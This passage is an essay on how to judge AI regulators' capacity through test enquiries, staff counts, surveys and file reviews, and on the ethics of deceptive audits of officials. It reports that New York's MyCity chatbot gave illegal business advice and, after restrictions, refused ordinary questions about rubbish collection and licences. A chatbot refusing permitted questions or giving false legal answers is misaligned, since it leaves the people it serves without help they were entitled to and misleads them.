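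A well-run office may still be good at both replying and overseeing. There is some support for this at the country level, where scores from the returned letters correlated moderately with ratings of the bureaucracy. There is less evidence for single agencies, and New York's department is one case.

A good reply might be only weak evidence that an authority can oversee AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine of the 27 EU authorities can oversee AI and 18 cannot. Seven of the nine able authorities answer the auditor well, and the other two are too busy to reply. Of the 18 that cannot oversee AI, 11 also answer well, because the question is easy. Seven of the 18 good replies (39%) therefore come from able authorities, compared with 33% of all authorities. Among the nine authorities that did not answer well, two (22%) are able. The auditor should therefore raise her estimate that an authority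 is able by about six percentage points after a good reply, and lower it by about 11 otherwise, as one would expect from an easy test.

A harder question would help only if less able authorities found it harder to answer than more able ones did. They might not if the answer is in published guidance that anyone can copy.

### Whether the enquiry resembles real mail

Auditors could adapt questions from the Service Desk's list, the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which draws on queries from the Commission's webinars and on questions that people sent in. However, people who attend webinars about a regulation are more likely to work for companies than to be victims of a bad hiring tool.

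AI is also changing the mail that authorities receive. In a small sample of cases that Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service recently reviewed, up to a third of the responses to its initial assessments appeared to be written by AI or with heavy help from it, its chief operating officer reports (Harris (2026), in *Embracing AI’s transformational impact on consumer complaints*). Some of these responses were clear and useful, but others cited laws that do not exist, which caseworkers had to spend time checking. In the most extreme cases, professional representatives sent more than 200 pages in response to a six-page provisional decision.

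The figure of a third comes from disputes already under way, in which staff guessed from the style which responses came from AI, so it may not apply to a regulator's ordinary post. But an auditor's email is short, polite and accurate about the law, and an office that handles it well may struggle with 200 pages of invented case law. In that case, test enquiries will overstate how well the office serves the people who rely on it.

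### Four authorities

In a hypothetical audit, an auditor sends each of four authorities eight questions over a year. She does not know the facts in the right-hand column.

| Authority | What the audit records | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| A small office with a friendly help desk | 8 replies, 7 correct, usually within two days | It explains the law well but employs no engineers and could not check a vendor's technical documents |
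| An expert office that sets public questions aside | 1 reply, correct, after ten weeks | Its investigators made two companies withdraw unlawful products that year |
| An office that refers every question elsewhere | 8 replies, all naming the right body | It knows who is responsible for what, and its technical skill is unknown |
| An office still waiting for its legal powers | No replies | Parliament has not passed the law, so it cannot yet oversee anyone |

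Ranked by response rate alone, the friendly office and the referring office tie for first, and the office with the best investigators comes just ahead of one with no powers.

An authority that sends helpful replies deserves a good score, because a small firm that wants to obey the law may need nothing more. If the authority lacks engineers, that weakness would show only when a company refused to cooperate. It could hire engineers or borrow them from another authority, but an auditor can't tell from its emails whether it has arranged to do so.

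The expert office can reasonably defend not replying, since investigators' time is scarce and stopping one dangerous product may do more good than answering a thousand emails. But Gardhouse and colleagues list complaints from citizens, and from companies that build on other firms' models, among the ways authorities learn about breaches, so an office that leaves its mail unread loses those leads. The expert office may instead be using complaints without writing back, as Article 85 allows. She can therefore report that the public cannot get an answer from this office, but not that it is unable to oversee AI.

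An office that correctly refers a question elsewhere scores 100% if a correct referral counts as a reply and zero if only an answer to the question does. When a bank customer writes to the Financial Conduct Authority about a refused loan, for example, the correct answer is a referral to the ombudsman. Whether the referral helped depends on the next office, so an auditor has to write there too. Otherwise, two offices that refer people to each other would both get full marks.

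One office in New York City could not have replied to an audit because it apparently had not been set up. In 2025 the city council passed a law to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which would assess the algorithms that city agencies use and set up a process for public complaints. The city was supposed to create the office by June 2026, and the budget included $1.4 million for six employees. In July, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported no sign that the office existed. An auditor who wrote to it that month would have recorded a failure, which would have been a fair judgement of the city government but not of the office's staff, since it had none.

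An office that exists but is still waiting for its powers can at least reply to explain that. Failing to do so is evidence of poor service, but the auditor still learns nothing about how well the office will investigate companies once it has those powers.

### What enquiries can reach

Enquiries are a good way to test whether the public can contact an authority and whether its staff pass questions to the right place. They can also test the staff's legal knowledge, if the law is clear enough for a reply to be right or wrong. An auditor can test consistency by asking the same question in different months and in different words. Consistency matters to companies because competitors could otherwise receive opposite advice.

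Enquiries can also test some technical understanding. Suppose a firm writes that its hiring tool is 98% accurate, and mentions in passing that it measured this on the same applications it used to train the tool. An official who understands the subject will point out that the figure is probably too high and that the firm needs to test the tool on new applications, while one who knows only the legal text may accept the figure. But the enquiry tests only the person who answers it, who may not work with the authority's engineers.

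Test enquiries mostly miss the work an authority does against resistance. The sender of a test enquiry asks for help, while a company under investigation may try to delay, withhold documents and sue. An exchange of emails does not show whether officials will arrive unannounced, insist on seeing the source code and defend a fine in court.

Overseeing AI also requires access to models and the computing power to test them. Testing an advanced model takes a great deal of computing power, and Gardhouse and colleagues found it unclear how the AI Office would get it, while the UK's AI Security Institute has priority access to national supercomputers. Both bodies could answer a question about the law equally well, so a good reply would not show whether an authority has the computing power to test models.

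Independence is almost as hard to observe. An authority inside a ministry may answer every question about the ban on emotion recognition correctly and then drop a case against a state-owned company after a call from the minister. An auditor could complain about a private company and a state-owned one and compare the replies, but both complaints would probably get a polite acknowledgement.

A reply shows how an office works in the week it is sent, so it cannot show whether the office will keep its capacity. The European Commission is seeking about 40 contract staff for the AI Office's enforcement team in 2027, but it reserves the right to postpone or stop the recruitment, depending on the budget (*Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2026). An excellent reply in December 2026 would not show whether the recruitment will go ahead. Repeated enquiries could detect a decline, but only once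 it had started. Staff counts and file reviews are closer measures of an authority's capacity than emails are.

### Unwilling or unable

A government that wants to fix an office's failure to answer has to know whether the office is unable or unwilling, though people who only need an answer won't care. Money and training help an office that lacks skill but do little for one whose minister prefers a regulator that stays quiet.

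Auditors can narrow down why an office fails to reply by asking it several kinds of questions. If it ignores even a request for its postal address, lack of knowledge about AI is not the reason. If it answers easy questions and ignores hard ones, it probably lacks knowledge or time. If it answers hard questions about private companies but ignores equally hard ones about the government's own systems, unwillingness becomes the more likely explanation. Any of these patterns could arise by chance when an auditor sends only a few messages.

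The Chinese pollution experiment separated the two more directly, because public attention to a complaint led bureaus to inspect more. An auditor of AI regulators could likewise compare private and public enquiries, though a mistaken public complaint may harm the company it names.

An office that is unwilling to investigate can also become unable to, for example if a government that doesn't want much regulation leaves engineers' posts empty. An office may also blame a lack of resources when it has other reasons for not acting. New York's department gave that explanation for not looking for violations itself, yet it later refused a recommendation to study why so few people complain, although the study would probably have cost less than an enforcement programme.

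### After the scores are published

Once newspapers rank authorities by their replies, heads of authorities will want better scores, and some ways of raising them don't improve oversight. Suppose an authority has ten staff. Two answer mail, and the other eight carry out five inspections each per year. The authority answers half its enquiries and makes 40 inspections. After a bad ranking, the head moves two inspectors to the mail. The response rate rises to 90% and the published score improves greatly, but the authority now makes only 30 inspections a year.

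Such changes can benefit the public, for example if the ranking embarrasses a lazy office into answering its mail. They do harm when an office improves its replies by taking time from work that auditors don't score, or when it learns to recognise test enquiries and treats those senders better than everyone else.

An office can also improve its figures by choosing what to count. New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to answer business owners' questions. The city's Office of Technology and Innovation, which built the chatbot, told auditors that more than 95% of its answers were accurate. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) explains that the office had divided by the number of prompts with a recorded answer. Dividing by the number of questions asked would have given between 84.8% and 92.7% for August 2025.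 The accuracy rate also left out answers that the office had marked as having "room for improvement".

The office and the auditors disagreed in the same way about users' opinions. People asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025 and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors reported 71% negative feedback (50 out of 70). The office preferred about 2.25% (roughly 50 out of 2,200), which treats everyone who gave no rating as satisfied. Neither figure is a good estimate of how many users were unhappy, since annoyed people may be more likely to leave a rating. Without assumptions about the users who gave no rating, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 99%.

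The office may have chosen its figures innocently. An outside auditor avoids the problem by fixing the denominator before she sends anything and counting every unanswered question as a failure. This also protects her against offices that raise their accuracy by declining difficult questions. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that after journalists exposed the chatbot's mistakes in 2024, the city improved some answers but also appeared to restrict which questions the chatbot would take. The Comptroller's auditors later saw it refuse ordinary questions about rubbish collection and business licences, saying it only covered city government.

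### Replies that a machine helped to write

A clear, well-written reply is weaker evidence than it used to be that the official understands the subject, because generative AI can write text on request. City & State found in New York City's 2025 report on its algorithms that at least one city agency and four mayoral offices had used ChatGPT for tasks that included drafting emails.

Regulators are adopting such tools quickly. In June 2026 the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), made up of four UK regulators (the Competition and Markets Authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and Ofcom), published a review of their use of generative AI. The DRCF (2026) reports that all four have given their staff AI productivity tools. One has built a system that finds relevant passages in an index of approved documents and gives them to a language model to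 base its answer on. This reduces invented answers but does not eliminate them. That system processes internal forms, so the review does not establish how many letters to the public AI has drafted. But the same technique would work well for the known-answer enquiries that auditors like to send.

Machines already answer the public directly in some places. At the Financial Conduct Authority, an AI voice bot points callers to the right organisation, such as the ombudsman, and other software gives staff information in real time (FCA). The bot was in use by July 2025, when the authority's chief data officer described it in a speech (Rusu (2025), in *Harnessing AI and technology to deliver the FCA’s 2025 strategic priorities*). Anyone who repeated New York's 12 calls in Britain could end up measuring how well the bot routes callers. The European Commission's *Design, Development and Deployment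 of Public-Facing Multilingual Chatbots* (2025) is a call for bids to build a chatbot that would explain the AI Act to small firms, use only official EU sources and disclose that it is a machine.

In 2024, The Markup and THE CITY found that New York City's MyCity chatbot told businesses they could take a share of their workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal in the city. It also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants with federal housing vouchers, and it failed to give the correct minimum wage. Days later, Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city had left it online. The city took it down only in February 2026, under a new mayor.

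The Comptroller's auditors had tested it again in the meantime. When they asked how a business should dispose of its rubbish, it replied that it had no information, but when they repeated the question in the same words, it gave a detailed answer. It answered a grammatical question about summer camps for a five-year-old but failed when the words were slightly out of order. Even writing "nyc" instead of "NYC" could change the response. The auditors warned that people with learning disabilities and people who speak English as a second language might get worse service.

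These failures also matter for the design of audits. An auditor who sends one question gets one answer from a chatbot that might have answered differently a minute later. If she writes in perfect English, she also sees the chatbot at its best. A wrong answer from a chatbot reveals little about the staff, since many city employees must have known the minimum wage that the chatbot got wrong.

A chatbot from 2023 is a poor guide to what an authority can buy in 2026, however, and better software makes a good reply even weaker evidence of capable staff. In the invented example with 27 authorities, 11 of the 18 that could not oversee AI answered well. If good software raised that number to 14, there would be 21 good replies, seven of them from authorities that could oversee AI. That is one third, the same share as among all 27 authorities, so the auditor would learn nothing about oversight from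 a good reply.

An auditor who measures service should give a correct machine-written reply full marks. The firm that asked about webcams needs to know that the software is illegal, whether an official or a program wrote the reply. Medicare's operators did far better when they had a script to read, and nobody thought that was cheating.

The objection even supports part of the inference about skill, because somebody has to test a tool to know that it is reliable. Several of the four UK regulators have developed pass-or-fail tests that compare a tool's output with reference answers, and the DRCF notes that preparing the questions and answers takes a lot of time. An authority whose tool is right month after month, including after the law changes, probably has staff or contractors who know the law and check the tool's answers against it. That takes skill, but a different skill from searching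 a vendor's code for the part that reads faces.

An auditor can put the same questions to a free public chatbot to see how much an authority adds. If the chatbot does as well, the authority's good score is evidence that the public can get correct information from the authority, but of little else. To learn what the staff know, the auditor has to ask something that published guidance does not settle. For example, Gardhouse and colleagues find it unclear whether an AI agent that trains a company's own employees counts as high-risk, because the Act's category for educational and vocational training institutions may or may not cover it. The auditor could ask an official to explain the office's view by phone, then change one fact, such as adding that the training leads to a certificate, and ask whether the answer changes.

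## What do staff counts, surveys and file reviews show?

Test enquiries miss much of an authority's work, so anyone judging AI authorities needs other evidence too. Researchers, journalists and auditors mostly use staff and budget figures, interviews with regulators, checks on whether governments have done what a law required, indices of AI policy, and reviews of case files.

### Staff and budgets

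Even a headcount can be hard to pin down. On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine the makers of general-purpose models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit responsible at 36 people. Two days later Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, cited a Commission official who gave 38 for the AI safety team. She also quoted the policy lead of SaferAI, a group that had called for firm enforcement, who thought about 35 people worked on enforcement. In late September the New York Times reported about 40 people in the safety unit, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

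The counts of 36 and 40 probably differ because people were counting differently, so they don't show that the unit grew over the summer. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had told a member of the European Parliament before August that the unit had more than 40 staff. A total may include or leave out contract staff, vacant posts, and officials on loan from national governments.

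Journalists can also mistake planned posts for real ones. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that the EU was expanding the office by 38 people. Soares had written the day before that the Commission had only proposed those posts, which still depended on the EU's 2027 budget.

Whether 36 or 40 people are enough depends on the target they are compared with. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to raise the number to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a Czech summary. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, attributes the same target to a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which wanted at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI. That target is better compared with the 72 staff in the safety team (38) and the regulation and compliance team (34) than with all 145 staff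 in the AI Office's six teams, which would make it look nearly met. Seventy-two is less than half of 160. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 people in those two units alone, as Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports. Both targets are advocates' judgements of what the work requires.

Budget comparisons have the same weakness. The UK's AI Security Institute began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million, according to Transformer. But the institute tests and studies models and has no power to fine their makers, so the two bodies need different resources. The AI Office's workload has also changed, because the July 2026 amendment widened the range of systems that it alone supervises. Christoph had warned that this would add to its shortage of resources. The office could therefore hire more people and still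 have fewer for each task.

A headcount also leaves out what the staff know and do. Virkkunen added that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent model makers its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. A team of about 40 can evidently ask questions promptly, but it may not be able to check the answers. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a November open letter to EU leaders whose signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example on how much computing power a company used.

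Comparable figures for national authorities should already exist. Article 70(6) of the AI Act requires member states to report to the Commission on their authorities' resources every two years, and the first reports were due by 2 August 2025. The Commission passes them to the AI Board, where member states' representatives can discuss them and make recommendations. The article does not require anyone to publish the reports, and none seems to be public. The first round may have contained little, since most governments had not yet appointed their authorities. A researcher could still request the reports under the EU's access-to-documents law, which also covers documents the Commission receives, though a member state may ask the Commission to withhold them.

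Governments would be a biased source even if the reports were public, because they set the budgets and so have a reason to call them adequate.

### Asking the regulators

The main problem with asking the authorities is that they have the opposite incentive. The best evidence comes from data protection authorities, which enforce the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and are the regulators most similar to the new AI authorities.

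For the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *GDPR in practice* (2024), researchers held 70 interviews at these authorities in all 27 member states between June 2022 and June 2023. At most authorities, they separately interviewed the head, the official in charge of international cooperation, and an official who dealt with complaints, investigations or penalties. A large majority of interviewees called the shortage of money and staff a major obstacle. They said that because of the shortage, many authorities put complaints ahead of their other tasks, since the GDPR obliges them to handle every complaint, including petty and repetitive ones. Some said their authority could not start investigations of its own.

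In the previous section, an invented authority raised its response rate by moving two inspectors to answering mail. The interviews suggest that a legal duty to answer can shift staff in much the same way at real authorities. If so, an authority can have an excellent response rate while carrying out hardly any inspections, and answering the mail might even be part of the reason it carries out so few. The authorities also handle the volume of mail with templates, automation and standard replies, and an auditor might score a well-chosen template as highly as a letter from an expert.

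The interviewees also explained why skilled staff are scarce. Private firms compete for the same lawyers and IT specialists, and in some countries the authority has to recruit through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists who then have to learn on the job. A headcount would not show this problem, and an email exchange would show it only if the question needed a specialist.

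All of this evidence comes from what regulators told the agency, and they are not neutral judges of whether they need a bigger budget. The agency had found similar gaps in 2010 and 2014, which makes the complaints more credible, although regulators had the same incentive then. Its report does not analyse budgets or numbers of investigations, so it cannot show whether the authorities that complained most were the worst funded.

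A questionnaire can cover many offices at low cost, but only those that answer it. In June 2020 Puljak et al. (2023) emailed 14 open questions about procedures and workload to the data protection authorities of 30 countries, the 27 EU members plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. One of the researchers worked at the Croatian authority and wrote from her official address, so the request came from a colleague. The researchers sent up to four reminders, three months apart. By July 2021, 13 authorities had answered (43%), including Croatia's own. Without Croatia, the figure is 12 of 29 (41%).

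Slovenia's authority replied that it didn't have the resources to supply the data. The 16 silent authorities may have been overstretched too, but nearly every authority reports a shortage, so that cannot explain why some answered and others did not. Puljak et al. cite a 2022 report in which 87% of European data protection authorities said they had too few staff and 77% said they had too little money. If 87% means 26 of the 30, and little had changed since the questionnaire, then at least nine of the 13 authorities that answered it were also short of staff by their own account.

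The authorities could have stayed silent for other reasons. They had no duty to take part, the email arrived in the first months of the pandemic, and the researchers wanted yearly figures going back to 2015, which some authorities had never collected. Failing to answer a survey is therefore weak evidence about capacity. Failing to answer a member of the public who asks for help is somewhat stronger evidence, because helping the public is part of an authority's job.

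Anyone planning an audit can use the survey answers that did come in to learn what each authority is supposed to do, then send test enquiries to check whether it does. Deadlines for answering requests for guidance ran from 30 days to 14 weeks, and those for complaints from 30 days to nine months. Norway's authority advised people by telephone, while Austria's gave legal opinions only within a formal complaint procedure. An auditor who emailed both authorities the same question and waited 21 days could give Austria's a low score even though it had followed its own rules.

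Small interview studies can explain how enforcement works, but they can't rank authorities. *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (Rossi and Parkin, 2026) draws on interviews with nine practitioners about websites designed to trick their users and software that detects such designs. Six of the nine worked at consumer or data protection agencies, and the researchers found participants through personal contacts and recommendations. The practitioners explained that after spotting a trick, a regulator still has to prove that the design breaks a particular legal provision, and can pursue comparatively few cases from the whole internet. An auditor would not have learned this by counting staff or emails. But Rossi and Parkin withheld the interviewees' countries to protect them, so nobody can use the study to judge a particular authority.

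### Tracking duties and counting laws

Researchers can also, without asking anyone, list everything a law requires the government to do and look for public evidence that it has done each thing. Trackers of which states have appointed AI authorities are a simple example.

Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) did this for the United States in *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, which they presented as a study of state capacity. They listed 45 requirements from two presidential orders and a 2020 statute on AI in the federal government. Using public information, they could confirm that officials had carried out only some of these, fewer than 40%. They also checked whether up to 220 federal agencies had published the required inventories of their AI uses. Nearly half had not, including some that demonstrably used machine learning.

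The result may understate compliance, because an agency could have met a requirement without publishing evidence that it did. The inventories are firmer evidence, since agencies were required to publish them. But publishing one took fairly little work, so the missing inventories may reflect low priority as much as low ability.

Stanford researchers later tracked President Biden's 2023 AI order in a similar way, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. After that, anyone using their list to follow agencies' progress had nothing to measure it against.

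In a regulatory sandbox, a company tests a new system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. The EU AI Act originally required every member state to have an AI sandbox by August 2026, and Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, collected public information on all 27 states' progress as of June 2025. A working sandbox would be better evidence of skill than a published contact address, because officials have to examine real systems alongside the people who built them, but a plan for a sandbox shows much less.

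Even a working sandbox is a doubtful sign that a country has capable regulators. Ahern lists 19 member states with sandboxes for financial technology, including Malta and Cyprus but not Germany or France. She suggests that limited expertise and staff may explain why some member states have none, but a large country might also prefer to use its supervisors' time for other work.

Governance indices compare whole countries. Stanford University's AI Index records AI laws and legislative activity in dozens of countries, and the consultancy Oxford Insights ranks 195 governments on about 40 indicators in its Government AI Readiness Index. Critics usually object that such indices measure activity, so a country gains by passing a law or publishing a strategy whether or not anyone carries it out. Denmark had an AI law in force in August 2026 but still had no supervisor for unlabelled deepfakes. The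 readiness index is also less suited to measuring oversight because it mainly covers how well prepared governments are to use AI themselves, and a government that buys AI well may still police it badly.

Defenders of indices can fairly reply that an authority cannot enforce anything without a legal basis, and that few other sources cover so many countries every year. The legal scholar Cary Coglianese distinguishes between a regulator's activities, the behaviour of the firms it regulates, and the problem the regulation was meant to solve. He argues that the best indicators usually measure the problem, but this is seldom possible yet for AI. Measuring only laws is risky. Rules on shell companies became stricter around the world, for example, while the conduct of the firms they regulate did not improve.

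### File reviews

Of the three methods, reading an authority's case files comes closest to judging its work directly. In New York, the Comptroller's auditors read case files and found potential problems that the department had missed. Staff counts and surveys could not have revealed these problems.

Reviewers usually need a legal right to see the files. In Europe, national audit offices could request them, and the European Court of Auditors could request the Commission's. The EU's rules on high-risk systems such as hiring tools do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so most national authorities will have few closed cases to review before then. File reviews also miss cases that an authority never opened, including any that a minister quietly blocked. An authority with ten careful investigations would also look better than one with 200 hurried ones, although the second may have stopped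 more unlawful systems.

### Where enquiries add something

The table sets these methods against the four things that people mean when they call an office capable.

| Method | Resources | Skill | Willingness | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and budget figures | The most direct measure, if everyone counts the same way | Qualifications only | A hint, if posts stay empty for years | Nothing |
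| Interviews and surveys | What regulators say they lack | Detail on hiring and training | Something, if staff speak freely | Little |
| Tracking duties | Nothing | Little | Something, where the duty is cheap to fulfil | Formal steps only |
| Indices of laws and strategies | Country-wide at best | Little | Stated intentions | Nothing |
| File reviews | Little | The most direct measure | Something, but only for cases the authority opened | Orders, corrections and fines |
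| Test enquiries | Little | Knowledge of the law, and routing | Something, from comparing kinds of question | The service an enquirer receives |

Test enquiries add the most in the last column, because none of the other methods shows what happens when an ordinary person writes in. The New York auditors could have read every file in the department without learning that 311 operators sent most callers elsewhere. Outsiders can also send enquiries without a legal right of access, and repeat them every year.

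Comparing an audit with the other methods is also the best way to test its construct validity, much as Chong and colleagues compared returned letters with ratings of the bureaucracy. The scores won't match perfectly, because chance affects both sets. A standard formula gives the correlation to expect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the audit × reliability of the other method)

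Suppose the true correlation between answering well and investigating well is as high as 0.8. If the audit's reliability is 0.5 and the file review's is 0.7, the expected measured correlation is only 0.47. With 27 authorities, the 95% confidence interval around a result of 0.47 runs from about 0.11 to 0.72. One comparison across the EU could therefore show that the two are related, but not how closely.

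As with the returned letters, national wealth could produce agreement between replies and investigations even if the two had nothing to do with each other. Comparing several regulators within each country would rule out that explanation and provide more than 27 cases.

If an audit is meant to measure public service, its results should agree with the authority's own records of how quickly and correctly it answered real enquirers. If it is meant to measure oversight, its results should agree with file reviews. The data protection interviews give a reason to expect that they might not, and that authorities with the same number of staff may even investigate less when they answer more enquiries.

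Researchers can test whether replies reflect oversight without waiting for the AI authorities, because the data protection authorities already have years of history. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights notes that existing reports give figures for their budgets, complaints and investigations. An auditor could send all 27 authorities the same questions this year and compare the replies with those figures. If the authorities that answered best had started the fewest investigations per employee, nobody should treat a ranking of AI authorities by their replies as a ranking of oversight.

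## Is it right to send test enquiries to regulators?

Sending the same test questions to 27 authorities takes up officials' time without their consent, and most correspondence audits also involve lying about who is asking. In 2021 two universities apologised for projects of this kind, one to British MPs and their staff and the other to the owners of small websites. An audit of AI regulators could avoid most, but not all, of the problems with those projects.

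### The case for testing

Answering the public is part of many officials' jobs, so a test enquiry asks them to do work they already do. The American Political Science Association gave this argument some weight in the ethical principles it adopted in April 2020. Its *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research* accepts covert or deceptive research on powerful people and institutions in some cases, even when it may do more than minimal harm. Officials are accountable to the public in ways that private people are not. The guidance counts everyone from cabinet appointees to police officers and teachers as public officials, so it covers the staff who answer an AI authority's mail.

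This argument is weaker for AI authorities, since the AI Act itself does not oblige them to reply to questions or complaints. Still, governments had to publish the authorities' contact details, and it is reasonable to check whether anyone answers.

The public also has an interest in the result. The 12 calls to 311 in New York revealed a failure that the department could not have found in its own complaint records. Audits have also influenced policy. *Measuring MPs' Responsiveness* (Campbell and Bolet, 2021) cites a British study of job applications in which employers responded to 10.7% of applicants with white-sounding names and 6.2% of those with ethnic minority names. David Cameron, then prime minister, quoted the study in a 2015 speech promoting name-blind recruitment.

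Advance notice would spoil the test, because officials who know they are being watched would probably treat people more fairly than usual. *Can We Reduce Deception in Elite Field Experiments?* (Landgrave, 2021) provides some evidence for this. The study tested the offices of US state legislators while deceiving them as little as possible. The offices discriminated against Hispanics, but did so less when they expected their behaviour to become public.

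None of these arguments shows that a particular audit is justified. In *Auditing ethics*, Crabtree and Dhima propose that researchers should weigh the harm an audit does against what people learn from it, and compare it with other ways of studying the same thing. The comparison matters because other methods also burden officials. If each of the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' 70 interviews took an hour, they used 70 hours of mostly senior officials' time, and they could not show how an office treats an ordinary enquirer. A critic who wants the audit stopped has to argue either that nobody needs to know this or that a less harmful method could reveal it.

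### The privacy emails

In 2021 computer scientists at Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands studied how websites handle requests under the GDPR and California's privacy law. According to Princeton's page for the study, their software searched popular websites for a suitable email address. If it rated an address as fairly likely to be suitable, it sent a message describing the study. If it rated the address as even more likely to be suitable, it could send several messages imitating real users.

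Princeton University (2021) sent the open version on 14 December. It introduced the senders as researchers and asked whether the site followed the two laws and, if not, why. The imitation messages caused most of the trouble. MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study* reports that they did not mention Princeton or research and asked for an answer within 45 days. California gives businesses the same time to answer a consumer's request for their data, so the messages could easily be mistaken for the first step in a legal claim. Some recipients feared an investigation or a lawsuit.

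Jeff Kosseff, who teaches cybersecurity law at the US Naval Academy, publicised the complaints. He had practised privacy law for more than a decade but would still have needed to do research to answer the questions, according to Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued* (2021). He thought many small site owners would have to pay a lawyer.

Princeton's ethics board had decided that the project was not research on human subjects, because it concerned websites' policies and the emails did not ask for personal information. That may be a correct reading of the rules, but the emails still frightened people who ran websites on their own. Jonathan Mayer, who led the study, apologised and permanently stopped the emails on 15 December. His team then wrote to recipients telling them to disregard the messages, and by 31 December it had deleted every response.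 Mayer also promised to publish a case study of what had gone wrong. In Crabtree and Dhima's terms, the project incurred nearly all of the costs and produced no findings. *Data ethics concerns halt academic study into subject access requests*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the project may have made it harder for real people to use their data rights.

A regulator is in a much stronger position than a hobbyist with a website, because it has lawyers and a question from a small firm doesn't threaten it. An auditor should nevertheless leave out legal deadlines and hints of court action, which would worry recipients, lead them to seek legal advice, and change what she is testing. With only 27 authorities, she can also check every address by hand.

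### The emails to MPs

King's College London and universities in Germany and the Netherlands ran the same experiment in their own countries to study how members of parliament treat constituents. From 2 November 2020, the researchers sent each of the 650 British MPs two short emails from invented constituents, who said they were worried about the pandemic and asked what the MP and their party would do to get the country through it. The researchers randomly varied the constituent's gender, ethnicity, occupation (cleaner or lawyer) and party.

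The university's ethics committee had rejected Campbell and Bolet's first application to run the British study. It would have preferred the researchers to tell MPs beforehand and let them opt out. The researchers objected that this would put MPs on their guard, and that those who opted out might differ from the rest. As a compromise, the researchers agreed to tell MPs afterwards and let them withdraw their data.

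The message that revealed the study caused an uproar in February 2021. BBC News' *Fake emails sent to MPs totally unacceptable* quotes the Speaker of the House of Commons, Lindsay Hoyle, who wrote to the university to complain. Sarah Owen, a Labour MP, said her office's workload had risen by over 300% during the pandemic. The GMB union, which represents MPs' staff, called the study an appalling misuse of their time. 161 MPs (25%) withdrew their data.

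MPs in Germany and the Netherlands made no such complaint, because ethics boards there had not required the researchers to tell them. Aarhus University in Denmark was the strictest. It would have let the researchers keep data only from politicians who agreed afterwards, so the Danish team cancelled its study. Pedersen et al. (2022) point out that one design received three different ethical evaluations, and call for more consistent rules in Europe. Anyone auditing authorities in 27 countries with local partners should expect ethics boards to disagree in the same way.

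Campbell and Bolet still defend the design, but regret much about how they carried out the study. They paused it when the pandemic began, then went ahead while the pandemic was still under way. They thought carefully about harm to MPs but too little about the caseworkers who would open the email and learn that a constituent was fake. They did not explain clearly that they were comparing groups of senders rather than rating individual offices. Junior researchers signed some of the messages and so received some of the abuse.

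In King's College London's *Research into MPs' responsiveness to constituents* (2022), Welch, the university's interim head, apologised but maintained that its committee had followed the rules correctly. An outside review followed, led by the MP and former universities minister Chris Skidmore. According to the same document, it concluded that researchers should use deception only in proportion to their purpose, and only if no feasible and rigorous alternative exists. The university promised that its research committee would consider how to apply this. King's College London's *Statement on Research Integrity 2021-22* also mentions a new working group on ethics procedures for social science, but doesn't link it to the MPs.

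Both universities had followed their own procedures, but both later apologised. These two cases show why APSA warns researchers that they cannot leave ethical judgement to review boards. American boards have also had less freedom since January 2019, when new federal regulations removed an exemption for research on public officials. APSA explains that under the old rules, a board could accept that a study might damage an official's reputation.

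### Deception without consent

Critics of the MPs study mostly objected to being lied to. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then leader of the House of Commons, called writing under a false name "cheating". Deception matters even when it does no damage, because it stops people from choosing whether to take part.

APSA distinguishes four kinds of deception, and an audit of AI authorities could involve any of them. Signing with an invented name is deception about identity. Claiming to run a start-up that needs advice is deception about activity, and hiding that the answer will be used in a study is deception about motive. The fourth kind is giving false information about the world, such as citing a court ruling that never happened. Omissions also count, so a researcher who signs her own name but asks a question whose answer she already knows is still deceiving the official. Deception about identity is usually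 the easiest kind to avoid, unless the study is about how offices treat different kinds of people.

The reply to this objection is that officials lose little when somebody asks them, under false pretences, to do their ordinary work. They would have answered a real Anna Weber, and the study doesn't look into their private lives. APSA allows researchers to forgo consent when the risk is minimal or when they are studying powerful institutions. It also endorses a Canadian policy that lets researchers study an institution critically without its permission, though they may still need permission from individuals they deal with.

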